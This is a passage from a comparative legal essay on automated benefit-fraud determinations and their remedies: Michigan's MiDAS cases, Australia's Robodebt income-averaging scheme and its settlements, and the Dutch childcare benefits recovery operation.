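Zahra's argument is stronger for Lucente and Herzog, because it is difficult to see what either man lost. The majority's rule makes more sense for the people MiDAS accused, though neither appeal was about them. When a program finds fraud overnight and nobody opens the file, no official has to look at it until the claimant protests. For those claimants, the missing step could have been the only human review before a hearing.

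### Lillian Scott's six documents

Lillian Scott's case shows how much can depend on which defect a notice has. She drew benefits from November 2012 to March 2014. On 9 May 2014 the agency issued her six documents under four case numbers: two determinations, two redeterminations and two statements of what she owed. It later seized her tax refunds and part of her wages. She protested on 30 March 2018, nearly four years after the notices, and the agency refused to reopen the case because the one-year limit had passed.

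Social Security claimants usually cannot get a court to review a refusal like that. Scott was able to seek court review, but the administrative law judge who heard her appeal did not believe her testimony that the notices had never arrived.

The Michigan Court of Appeals first ruled in March 2022, a little over seven months after *Lucente*. It held that the two redeterminations were invalid, despite the claimant's delay, because no determination had come before them. It gave her 30 days to appeal the two determinations because it saw no adequate proof that the agency had sent them. In 2023, the Michigan Supreme Court reversed the ruling on the determinations, agreeing with a dissenting judge that the evidence supported the finding against her, and sent the case back.

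In *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), the Michigan Court of Appeals therefore had to assume that the claimant had received everything, and asked whether she could have understood it. In the fraud notice, the agency told her that her actions showed she had misled it or concealed something, but it did not identify the actions. The agency said the explanation was in the other determination, which stated that she had left her job voluntarily. That notice had a different case number, cited a different section of the act and contained no accusation that she had lied about why she left. The court held that the fraud notice violated her right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Judge Redford, whose earlier dissent the Supreme Court had adopted, dissented again.

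Scott asked the court to cancel the fraud finding, but the court gave her only 30 days to contest it. The other determination, which had disqualified her from benefits, was clear enough, and it was final because she had not challenged it within a year.

Scott got complete relief from two of the findings because no determination had been made first, but the unconstitutional notice gave her only a chance to argue. A finding without a determination was close to void, since no delay could make it valid. That idea would matter more in Australia. The ruling is unpublished, so other Michigan courts need not follow it. Deadlines also affected claimants unevenly. Lucente did not appeal against his 2010 notices until 2016, yet an administrative law judge accepted that he had good cause.

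### When the clock for compensation starts

The first settlement came in early 2017 in *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal case brought by claimants and the Sugar Law Center in Detroit. The agency agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and to review its findings. It also agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email and to hold off collecting while an appeal was pending, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It had already adopted most of these practices by then.

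Compensation took another seven years and came through a different case, brought by Grant Bauserman. On 3 December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910. He protested online and on time. The hearings office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund on 16 June 2015 without having resolved his protest. On 30 September, three weeks after he sued on behalf of everyone in his position, the agency decided that he had been entitled to his benefits and called its earlier decisions "null and void". It later returned his money.

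Michigan gives people six months to bring such a claim against the state. The state argued that the six months ran from the notice, so Bauserman's deadline would have been 3 June 2015, thirteen days before the agency took anything from him. The Court of Appeals agreed in 2017 and dismissed the case. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in April 2019. It held that the harm in such a claim is losing property without a fair procedure, so the six months start when the state first takes something.

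This meant that Bauserman and another claimant, Teddy Broe, had met the deadline, but a third, Karl Williams, had lost his property too early to meet it. McCormack wrote separately to question whether such strict deadlines should apply to constitutional claims at all, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2020).

The ruling was much fairer than the state's position, but it still excluded most of the people affected. The time limit ran from the first seizure and did not restart with later ones. Bauserman had sued on 9 September 2015, so only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015 could join. That reduced a pool of up to about 40,000 people to 8,205, of whom 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. The people MiDAS had accused first, who might have been losing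 wages for more than a year, got nothing from the case.

### Damages under the state constitution

The state also argued that the claimants could not sue for money at all. Michigan's constitution forbids taking property without due process but does not mention compensation, and the agency said that people already had a remedy in the ordinary appeals. Four of the seven justices on the Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

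Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that a right without a remedy is only a hope, so courts can award damages for a violation of the state constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided a remedy at least as protective. The appeals system was not enough, because these claimants objected to the agency taking their property before giving them a proper chance to respond, and were not arguing about their entitlement to benefits.

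Viviano, joined by Zahra, thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. In his view, a court could order officials to stop violating the constitution, but deciding when the public should pay for a violation was a matter of policy. He also thought the majority's test gave legislators little guidance, because a remedy would count as adequate only if it matched what the judges would have chosen. Justice Elizabeth Clement would have kept an older test and refused damages under it.

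The policy objection has some force, since damages come from taxpayers who did nothing wrong. But if the state had only had to repay the money it took, taking it would have left the state no worse off than waiting. Bauserman got his tax refund back after months without it, under an accusation of fraud that the agency later withdrew.

Three months after the ruling, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024. Everyone who qualified was to receive more than the state had taken from them. Divided equally among the 3,206 people who claimed, the fund comes to about $6,200 each before lawyers' fees. Many cheques were smaller, at $1,600 according to a January 2024 Detroit Free Press headline listed in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, on the website of the claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers.

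### The companies and the supervisors

Cahoo, Mendyk and three others sued in federal court instead, against agency officials and the companies that helped build MiDAS. FAST Enterprises signed a contract in 2011 to configure almost all of the system and write the templates for its letters. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, managed the project and advised on catching fraud.

Both companies said the agency had made the decisions, and there was evidence for this. The agency supplied the logic trees, and its witnesses testified that no contractor had chosen the wording of the notices. CSG had recommended that an examiner review the computer's proposed decisions and that the questionnaire explain the accusation more clearly. But it had also recommended averaging earnings when nobody supplied better figures, and changing a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because doing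 so seemed too punitive.

The companies argued that they had not caused the harm, but the district court refused to dismiss the claims against them on that ground. They had worked closely with the agency on a system that included the defective notices, which was enough of a connection for the case to continue, though the court did not rule that they were liable. The division of labour made blame hard to assign, because FAST could say it had coded the rules it was given and CSG could say it had only offered advice.

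The court then declined to let the case proceed as a class action, which left a handful of claimants. In June 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors. Public officials are generally immune from damages unless they violated law that was clear at the time. Chief Judge Sutton (2023) wrote in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that the agency had offered the remaining four claimants several procedural protections before it took anything from them, and that they had not shown that these procedures violated clearly established law. The appeals court also refused to let another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, join the case because she had asked too late.

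### After the settlement

Before the agency had paid out the *Bauserman* money, it was settling another case about collecting too soon, *Saunders v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The claimants said that during the pandemic the agency had demanded repayment before deciding whether their protests were valid or on time. More than 23,000 people stood to receive an average of just over $1,400 each under a preliminary settlement, and the judge scheduled a final hearing for April 2025, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025). These collections did not depend on an algorithm accusing anyone of fraud, but as in Bauserman's case, the agency pursued the money despite having people's objections.

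Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Appeals Commission still dismisses late appeals. In one case, a claimant had until 15 July 2024 to appeal, but the commission did not receive the appeal until 3 November 2025. The commission dismissed it because it can consider only appeals filed within 30 days (*Order Dismissing Appeal for Lack of Jurisdiction from ALJ Order*).

Legislators have proposed further changes to section 62. A bill introduced in 2025 would create an appeal process for people who received benefits improperly, and related bills would strengthen the rules on hardship and waiver (MichiganVotes, *2025 House Bill 5006*, 2025). The agency has also promised to replace the computer system it acquired under Governor Rick Snyder, who was in office when MiDAS opened. Federal money for such work has become less certain. In October 2026, Michigan and 13 other states sued the US Department of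 Labor for taking back several million dollars meant for improving their unemployment systems (Hedin, *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding*, 2026).

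## Robodebt, 2015 to 2026: debts without a lawful basis

Australia's Robodebt scheme spread income over as much as a year, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. The Australian government sent the resulting bills to several hundred thousand people and later conceded that it had no legal basis for them. Social Security's reopening rules offer little guidance on such a case because they assume that the old decision was valid, even if it was mistaken.

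### A$1,000 in every fortnight

Many Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings fortnightly to Centrelink, the government's payment agency. From July 2015 Centrelink compared those reports with tax office records. The tax records gave totals for longer periods, so Centrelink assumed that a person had earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period.

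Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. She truthfully reports no earnings. The program divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year.

| | First 13 fortnights, in work | Last 13 fortnights, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

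She now appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefit. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 would have cut it to A$100, the program calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight and bills her A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. It can also understate a real overpayment. If the woman had secretly earned A$2,000 a fortnight while on benefit and nothing before, the program would have found only half of her hidden income. But people who need benefits for part of a year usually have uneven earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who examined averaging for the Royal Commission, points to students as an obvious example, since the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

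Before they expanded the scheme in September 2016, officials had pilot results showing that averaging gave a wrong result in 95 per cent of cases and that most of the errors made the debt too large (O’Brien and Chen, 2024, *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*).

### Proving what you earned years ago

Centrelink first sent the recipient a letter that pointed out the discrepancy and gave her a deadline to confirm or correct her income. If she did not reply, or could not produce enough payslips and bank statements, the program replaced the income she had reported with the average. Centrelink then sent her a demand for repayment. If she did not pay, the government could take her tax refund, withdraw money from her bank account, reduce her later benefits or sue her, and it could add a penalty.

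The burden of proof therefore fell on recipients, who often needed payslips from employers they had left years before. Centrelink had previously told people to keep such records for only six months, according to O'Brien and Chen's account of the Royal Commission's findings. It sent some letters to old addresses, and at first its letters didn't include the helpline number for these debts.

Older debts favoured the government because recipients were less likely to still have the records to disprove them. Without those records, the debt Centrelink had calculated from averaged income stood. The 2016 repeal of the six-year limit on lawsuits to recover debts removed one safeguard against such old claims.

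Three private firms collected many of the debts on commission and earned about A$11.6 million between 2015 and 2021. A Senate committee heard that some collectors threatened to seize people's belongings or wages, which they had no power to do.

The Royal Commission found that the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) gave a total of at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. The government had collected A$751 million of this. Carney's count of 526,000 people is higher again. The class action in *Prygodicz* had about 648,000 members because it also included people whose debts Centrelink had calculated from their own payslips.

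### How the proposal reached Cabinet

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services was in charge of benefits policy and law. In late 2014, Human Services asked Social Services about averaging earnings. Lawyers at Social Services replied that the statute required the use of actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not comply with it.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge Beach (2026) quotes at length the Royal Commission's account of what happened to this advice. In February 2015, officials told ministers in a written briefing that, according to Social Services, the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the briefing on 20 February. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that the plan needed no legislation. They had left out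 any mention of averaging and falsely written that the way Centrelink assessed income would not change. The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew about the earlier advice and did not ask why it had apparently been reversed. Morrison, who later became prime minister, has rejected the findings against him.

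The Royal Commission concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair, cruel and probably illegal. News outlets were reporting many complaints, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had begun an investigation, but the government kept the scheme and attacked its critics. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. It also found that officials had used deception to influence the Ombudsman's report.

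Centrelink started about 220,000 reviews under the scheme before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, according to a footnote in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). Stopping the scheme in early 2017 would have prevented about four-fifths of these reviews, though not all of them led to debts.

### Twenty-nine rulings that changed nothing

Recipients could take disputes to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed federal agencies' decisions. Murphy found that the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by 30 May 2017. The government neither changed its practice nor appealed to a court.

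It could do this because each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level decisions on social security, so other recipients had no easy way to learn that someone with the same kind of debt had won. Even the official in charge of internal reviews at Human Services told the Royal Commission that she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were legally unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

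The department also had little to gain from an appeal. If it accepted a tribunal loss over the woman's A$5,200, it gave up that sum and could go on collecting from everyone else. If it appealed and lost, the court judgment would count against every averaged debt. The woman could not appeal either, because she had won.

In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid challenged averaging in court on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The department then recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide, so Legal Aid had to find another client. The Dutch benefits service's hundred or so unpublicised settlements had a similar effect.

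Murphy thought that following the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them would have prevented much of the hardship. An agency can have good reasons not to follow a tribunal everywhere, because members disagree with each other and a single ruling may be wrong, but the way to find out whether a ruling is wrong is to appeal it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that both departments identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions that matter for law or policy. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* described these proposals as a way to stop officials from ignoring the tribunal again. Publication is probably more useful, because later recipients can cite a published decision whatever senior officials think of it.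 However, under either proposal an agency could keep losing cases without changing its practice or appealing.

### Invalid decisions and mistaken ones

Legal Aid's next client was Deanna Amato. On 27 November 2019, Australia's federal government agreed to a Federal Court declaration that its demand against her was "not validly made", because the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed the amount demanded. Earlier that month, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

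The Federal Court declared what both sides had already accepted, and nobody argued the government's side. The court gave no reasoned judgment against averaging, though the government never got a ruling in favour of it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later described the outcome as a finding that the scheme was unlawful.

The legal point is simple. Under the Social Security Act, a person owes a debt if she received a benefit to which she was not entitled. Entitlement depends on fortnightly income, and a yearly total alone does not show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. In 2021 the court declared a decision invalid if Centrelink had relied solely on averaged tax data to assume that a person had earned more than she reported, with no other evidence that her pay was steady. This leaves room for averaging where there is such evidence, for instance a contract with a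 fixed salary. (Income apportionment, another method Centrelink used, spread earnings from a payslip across fortnights and raised a separate legal problem.)

Whether finality can protect a wrong decision depends on the kind of error. Suppose a Centrelink officer collects a man's payslips, weighs them and reaches a total that is A$300 too high. The decision is wrong, but the officer had the power to make it and had evidence for it, so it generally binds the man until someone changes it on review.

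An official may be able to remake a decision that was outside their legal power. In *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Bhardwaj* (2002), an immigration tribunal had upheld the cancellation of a student's visa without noticing that he had asked for a later hearing because he was ill. When it realised its mistake, it heard him and decided in his favour. The minister argued that the tribunal had used up its power with the first decision. The High Court of Australia disagreed, and two of its judges wrote that a decision with such a serious legal error is properly regarded as no decision at all.

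An unlawful Robodebt demand therefore remained unlawful even if the recipient missed every opportunity to appeal. In Michigan, Lillian Scott got two of the findings against her cancelled on similar reasoning, because the agency had skipped a compulsory step. Dutch civil courts, by contrast, treated a final decision against a parent as lawful.

But the legal concept of invalidity protects people less than it seems to. Until a court or the government says that a demand is invalid, the agency can keep collecting, and most people will pay. Anyone who wants their money back must sue before the deadline for claims, which applies whether or not the demand was valid.

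A person may still have owed money even if the demand for it was invalid. In the class action, the government admitted that it could not establish a debt by averaging, but argued that some people had been overpaid, which gave it a "juristic reason" (a separate legal ground) for keeping their money. The recipients' lawyers replied that Australian law recognised no such defence. The parties settled before a court could decide.

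The government's argument had some merit, because the statute made a real overpayment of A$1,000 a debt however badly officials had calculated it. But the government had taken money without evidence that it was owed, and wanted to keep it because such evidence might exist. To use the defence fairly, it would have had to reconstruct each person's fortnightly income, and it had introduced averaging to avoid that work.

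### Refunds, cancelled debts and the 2021 settlement

On 29 May 2020 the government announced that it would refund all payments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, along with the interest and fees it had charged. Refunds began in late July. About 52,000 people had paid nothing, and the government reduced their debts to zero.

Giving refunds without requiring proof treated some people unequally. Suppose Centrelink really had overpaid two men by A$1,000 each. One ignored the letter, received a debt based on averaged income and paid it. The other sent in his payslips, and staff worked out the correct amount. Only the first man got his money back, even though the second had cooperated. Reviewing each case would have been fairer between the two men, but it would have meant asking hundreds of thousands of people for their old payslips again.

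Katherine Prygodicz and others had started the class action in November 2019, a week before the *Amato* declaration. They claimed restitution of the money and damages for negligence, including for distress. In November 2020, on the day a two-week trial was due to start, the government agreed to pay A$112 million without admitting liability.

By the time Murphy considered the settlement, the government had refunded A$707.9 million and had promised to refund the rest. The remaining dispute was mainly over the benefit it had gained from holding the money, so the A$112 million settlement was effectively interest. Each person's share depended on how much the government had taken and how long it had kept it. Shares averaged about A$280 across the roughly 394,000 people who qualified, before A$8.4 million in legal costs.

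The settlement included no compensation for distress. People wrote to the court about hardship, shame at being called cheats, and relatives who had taken their own lives. Murphy found some of these letters heart-wrenching, but he doubted that the government had owed recipients the duty of care that a negligence claim requires. He also saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

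About 202,000 members of the class action got nothing from the settlement and still lost the right to sue over the same matters. Centrelink had calculated their debts from payslips and similar records. Their lawyers argued that these debts were tainted because Centrelink had obtained the payslips through an unlawful process. Murphy thought this argument would probably fail, since the income figures were accurate. He let the 680 people who had objected leave the class action and keep their right to sue, but the settlement bound everyone else.

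### The second settlement

The Royal Commission led to the reopening of the 2021 settlement, which was supposed to be final. The next government set up the commission in August 2022, and it published thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal, more than three years late. They argued that the new evidence supported a claim for misfeasance in public office. For such a claim to succeed, an official must have acted without legal power and either known this or been recklessly indifferent to it. The official must also have intended harm, known that it was likely or been recklessly indifferent to the risk.

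The government agreed to settle in July 2025, the month before the appeal was due to be heard. On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 approval, allowed the misfeasance claim into the case and approved the new settlement. Because both sides consented, he did not have to decide whether new evidence was enough to undo a final settlement against the government's wishes.

The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. The new amount includes A$475 million for compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme. Omni Bridgeway, which helped finance the appeal in return for a share of the proceeds, gets A$35 million of the compensation, about half of the A$71.25 million it sought. After that and some small payments, about A$440 million is left for claimants.

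According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the new money covers losses such as distress and psychiatric illness. It does not cover the debts or interest on them, because the government had already dealt with both.

| Situation | 2021 settlement | 2026 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged debt, at least partly paid | A share of the A$112 million | A$1,750 without further proof, or an individual assessment |
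| Averaged debt, never paid | No money; the debt stays cancelled | A$1,000 with proof of loss, or an individual assessment |
| Averaged debt that staff later recalculated from other evidence | A share for some, nothing for others | A$1,750 if the person had paid more than the new figure; otherwise A$1,000 with proof of loss; or an individual assessment |
| Debt calculated only from the person's own records after a Robodebt letter | Nothing | Nothing |
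| Close to someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to, and psychiatrically ill as a result | Not included | An individual assessment |

People who choose an individual assessment can claim up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Aggravated damages, which compensate for an official's especially hurtful behaviour, have no cap. The administrators expect to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and to finish the individual assessments by the end of July 2028, nearly nine years after the government stopped averaging.

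Unlike the 2021 payments, the 2026 settlement required people to register. The deadline was 6 March, though the court later relaxed it for some latecomers. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is roughly a fifth of the original class, although some of the others could not have claimed anything. One objector told the court that people in difficult circumstances were the least likely to realise they had to register. Any unspent money goes back to the government, so the government benefits when eligible people do not register.

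Registration is harder to avoid when compensation depends on what each person suffered, because the government's records show who paid but not who became ill. SBS News reported in 2023 that the Royal Commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred higher benefit rates for everyone. The A$60 million administration budget lends some support to the concern about complexity. But higher benefits would have gone mostly to people Robodebt had not affected, and would have missed its victims who no longer claimed benefits.

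A payment could also have reduced a claimant's current benefits if Centrelink had counted it as income. The government introduced the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill on 10 September 2026, and the Senate passed it a week later, according to the parliamentary tracker OPAX (*Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* set different timetables for protecting payments from income tests and from tax, though news reports such as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* treated the two as one measure. The government gave priority to the changes to social security, veterans' payments and disability support, so that payments could start before the end of 2026, and planned to legislate the income tax exemption later, by the end of June 2027.

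### Adding up the cost

SBS News put the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the A$1.763 billion in debts and the two settlements. But more than A$1 billion of those debts went uncollected, and the government had no lawful basis for demanding that money, so cancelling those debts cost it no cash. Adding the refunds to the A$1.763 billion would overstate the cost further, because that figure already includes the refunded debts.

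| Item | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | About A$751 million | Money people had paid, returned to them |
| Unpaid debts cancelled | About A$1 billion | Demands withdrawn; no cash changed hands |
| 2021 settlement | A$112 million | Mostly interest, with legal costs included |
| 2026 compensation | A$475 million | Damages for other losses, including the funder's A$35 million |
| 2026 costs | Up to A$73.5 million | Lawyers and administration |

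The two settlements therefore cost up to A$660.5 million beyond the refunds, not counting the government's own spending. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* listed A$971 million in costs across government agencies and A$30 million for the Royal Commission. It also listed A$1.2 billion for "debt settlement", which does not separate refunds from cancelled debts. The magazine noted that nobody knew whether the scheme had recovered enough genuine overpayments to cover its costs.

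### What happened to the people responsible

The Royal Commission used a sealed chapter to refer individuals for further action. The referrals went to the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Public Service Commissioner and a law society, according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. A referral is a request to investigate and does not establish that anyone did wrong.

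In September 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that twelve current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times between them. The penalties for those still employed included fines and demotions, but the commissioner could not impose these on people who had left. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law so that the service could make a formal disciplinary declaration against former employees and agency heads.

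The National Anti-Corruption Commission first decided not to investigate the six people referred to it, then reversed that decision in early 2025. Its March 2026 report describes interviews and private hearings with more than 40 witnesses, including all six (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026). The Commission did not re-examine the scheme as a whole.

The misfeasance claim concerned five senior officials, four from Human Services and one from Social Services. Beach thought the case was stronger for the period after the start of 2017, and that if the officials were liable, holding the government liable too would have been "smooth sailing". But the government settled without admitting anything, so no court will decide what the five knew. The compensation comes from public funds, and a different government agreed to pay it in 2025 from the one that had counted on the savings in 2015.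 This fits Levinson's doubt that making a government pay changes how officials behave.

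## The Dutch recovery operation, 2020 to 2026: reopening cases on a mass scale

Australia cancelled its debts based on averaged income as a group and left compensation for distress to a lawsuit. The Dutch government assessed each parent's history and paid compensation under a special statute, along with debt relief and help for children and former partners. By December 2026 nearly every parent who had applied had received a decision on basic compensation, but thousands were still waiting for money for their more serious losses.

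### A new claim instead of an appeal

The Recovery Operation Act of 2022 (Wet hersteloperatie toeslagen), which built on schemes the government had started in 2020, gave parents a new claim that avoided the rules keeping final decisions closed. Parents apply for compensation for how the benefits service treated them, whether or not they appealed at the time and however old the decision is. According to *Vragen van het lid Dijk (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Dijk and Palmen, 2025), an exchange of parliamentary questions and answers, the service accepts that it must assess every benefit year a parent asks about.

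A parent counts as a victim on any of three grounds. The first is that the service treated her with bias, either because it suspected a whole group, as in CAF 11, or in how it handled her own file. The second is that it applied the law too harshly, as it did under the all-or-nothing rule. The third is that it wrongly accused her of intent or gross negligence and refused her an affordable payment plan. In this third group the debt was usually correct, but the service wronged parents in how it collected it.

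Sandra Palmen, whose internal memo had criticised the service in 2017, later became the state secretary in charge of the operation.

### From application to payment

Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply. The service first quickly checked whether an applicant was likely to be a victim and, if so, paid her €30,000 without calculating her loss. This flat payment, which the government announced in December 2020, is known as the Catshuis scheme after the prime minister's official residence.

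A full assessment followed. A personal caseworker wrote down the parent's account, searched the service's systems year by year and, if she was a victim, apologised on the government's behalf. The service then worked out her compensation. For financial harm, it added 25 per cent of the money she had lost. For distress, it added €500 for every half-year between the first bad news about her benefit and the decision on her full assessment.

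Suppose the service wrongly took €8,000 from a mother, first wrote to her about it in January 2013 and completed her assessment in January 2025. She is due the €8,000, another €2,000 for financial harm and €12,000 for distress, a total of €22,000 before interest and costs, so she keeps the full €30,000. Each year of delay adds €1,000 to the distress payment, but a parent whose total stays below €30,000 receives no extra money.

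By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the service had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), a progress report to parliament. Recognised parents received an average of about €40,400 in basic compensation. Recognition also gave them and their families access to other schemes.

| Scheme | What it offers | Position at the end of 2025 |
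|---|---|---|
| Basic compensation | At least €30,000 | 43,301 parents paid |
| Debts to public bodies | Cancellation of debts from before 2021 | About €1.06 billion cancelled |
| Debts to private creditors | Payment of arrears that arose between January 2006 and June 2021 | €215.8 million paid |
| Children | Up to €10,000, depending on age | 115,368 children paid |
| Former partners | €10,000 | 5,261 people paid |
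| Further damage | Compensation for losses beyond the basic payment | About 3,300 parents compensated |

The debt scheme exists because many parents would otherwise have had to hand their compensation to creditors. It leaves out informal loans, such as those from relatives, because officials could seldom separate the arrears from the rest of the loan. A parent who borrowed from her sister to repay the state therefore got less help under this scheme than one who stopped paying her energy bill, though the first parent could claim the underlying loss as further damage.

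Children receive their payment, about €7,000 on average, however little the service took from their parents. For any larger loss, the government has so far compensated the parent on behalf of the whole family. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). The ruling concerns one family, but the service has recognised more than 122,000 children. Eight days after the ruling, three members of parliament questioned the state secretary about it (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

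### How the service decides disputed cases

The first check was quick partly because it looked at little, and it missed many victims. The full assessment recognised 14,805 parents whom the first check had not, according to the state secretary's answers to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). That is about a third of everyone recognised. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after failing the first check. Some would probably have succeeded, though their cases may have been weaker on average.

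Before the service rejects a claim for any year, it must ask an independent panel, the Commissie van Wijzen ("committee of the wise"), for advice. The panel had dealt with about 34,500 cases by the end of 2025. In 2025 it disagreed with the service in just over 3 per cent of cases, and the service has always followed its advice.

A parent who is still dissatisfied can object, and a separate advisory committee considers many of the objections. The service had received 19,903 objections by the end of 2025 and dealt with 11,200 of them. Nearly half of those it dealt with ended without a formal decision, often in a settlement. Where the service made a decision, it upheld 37 per cent of the objections at least in part, usually because it had to adjust the compensation or assess a year it had left out. Only 92 parents won recognition as victims by objecting. The courts uphold about 6 per cent of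 the appeals that follow.

The more common complaint is that the service does not decide at all. Dutch law lets people claim a penalty from an authority that misses a deadline, and the service had paid about €59 million in such penalties by the end of 2025. Courts had ordered it to decide by a set deadline 17,937 times, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. In June 2026 the Council of State found that the service had become gridlocked, but two district courts went on imposing penalties, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026). The courts have a point, since a right to a decision means little if the authority can ignore it without consequence. But when there are too few lawyers to handle the objections, an order for one parent may mainly move her ahead of the others.

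### The letters that turned out to be on record

The service had often cut a parent's benefit because she had not answered a letter. When the recovery operation began, its staff believed that the old mailing records were incomplete, and they could find copies of letters only from 2017 onwards. They therefore adopted a generous rule, which had broad support in parliament. If a parent said a letter had never arrived and staff could not find a copy, they accepted her account and treated the cut as biased.

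In the summer of 2024 the service learned of a database of the letters and reminders it had sent and the replies it had received. Government auditors examined the database, and the Ministerie van Financiën concluded that it was reliable. The ministry nevertheless told parliament in March 2026 that it would not reopen any recognition because of the database. Staff do consult it when a parent objects, so its records can count against a parent who asks for more but not against one who accepted her first decision.

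In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, each of whom had received €30,000 or more. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC also reported that senior officials and politicians had ignored several warnings, and that the extra cases had delayed help for real victims. If the estimate is right, nearly half of the recognitions were wrong, at a cost of at least €600 million.

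The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. That objection is fair, because staff stopped looking for other signs of bias once they had found a missing letter. A parent whose letter turns up in the database may still have been a victim for another reason. But some of the mistakes were large. A court found that a family who had received almost €700,000 was "with today's knowledge" not a victim of bias, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026).

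The government does not plan to recover the money. The act allows recovery only from people who deliberately gave false information, or who knew or should have known that they were not entitled to compensation. This is close to the German rule for wrongly granted benefits, and the reasons are the same. The state chose to believe these parents, apologised to them and paid them, and many will have spent the money.

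Those reasons are weaker for money the state has not yet paid. Parents it recognised by mistake can also claim for further damage, and those awards are often much larger than €30,000. Letting someone keep a past payment protects her reliance on it, but making another payment on the same mistaken basis does so only if she has already made plans that depend on it.

### Fixed sums or individual proof

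About 60 per cent of recognised parents received no more than the €30,000 minimum. Members of parliament asked how often the payment exceeded the actual loss, and the state secretary gave the distribution of payments but did not estimate losses. The payment must have been much larger than the loss in many cases, since some parents had repaid less than €2,000.

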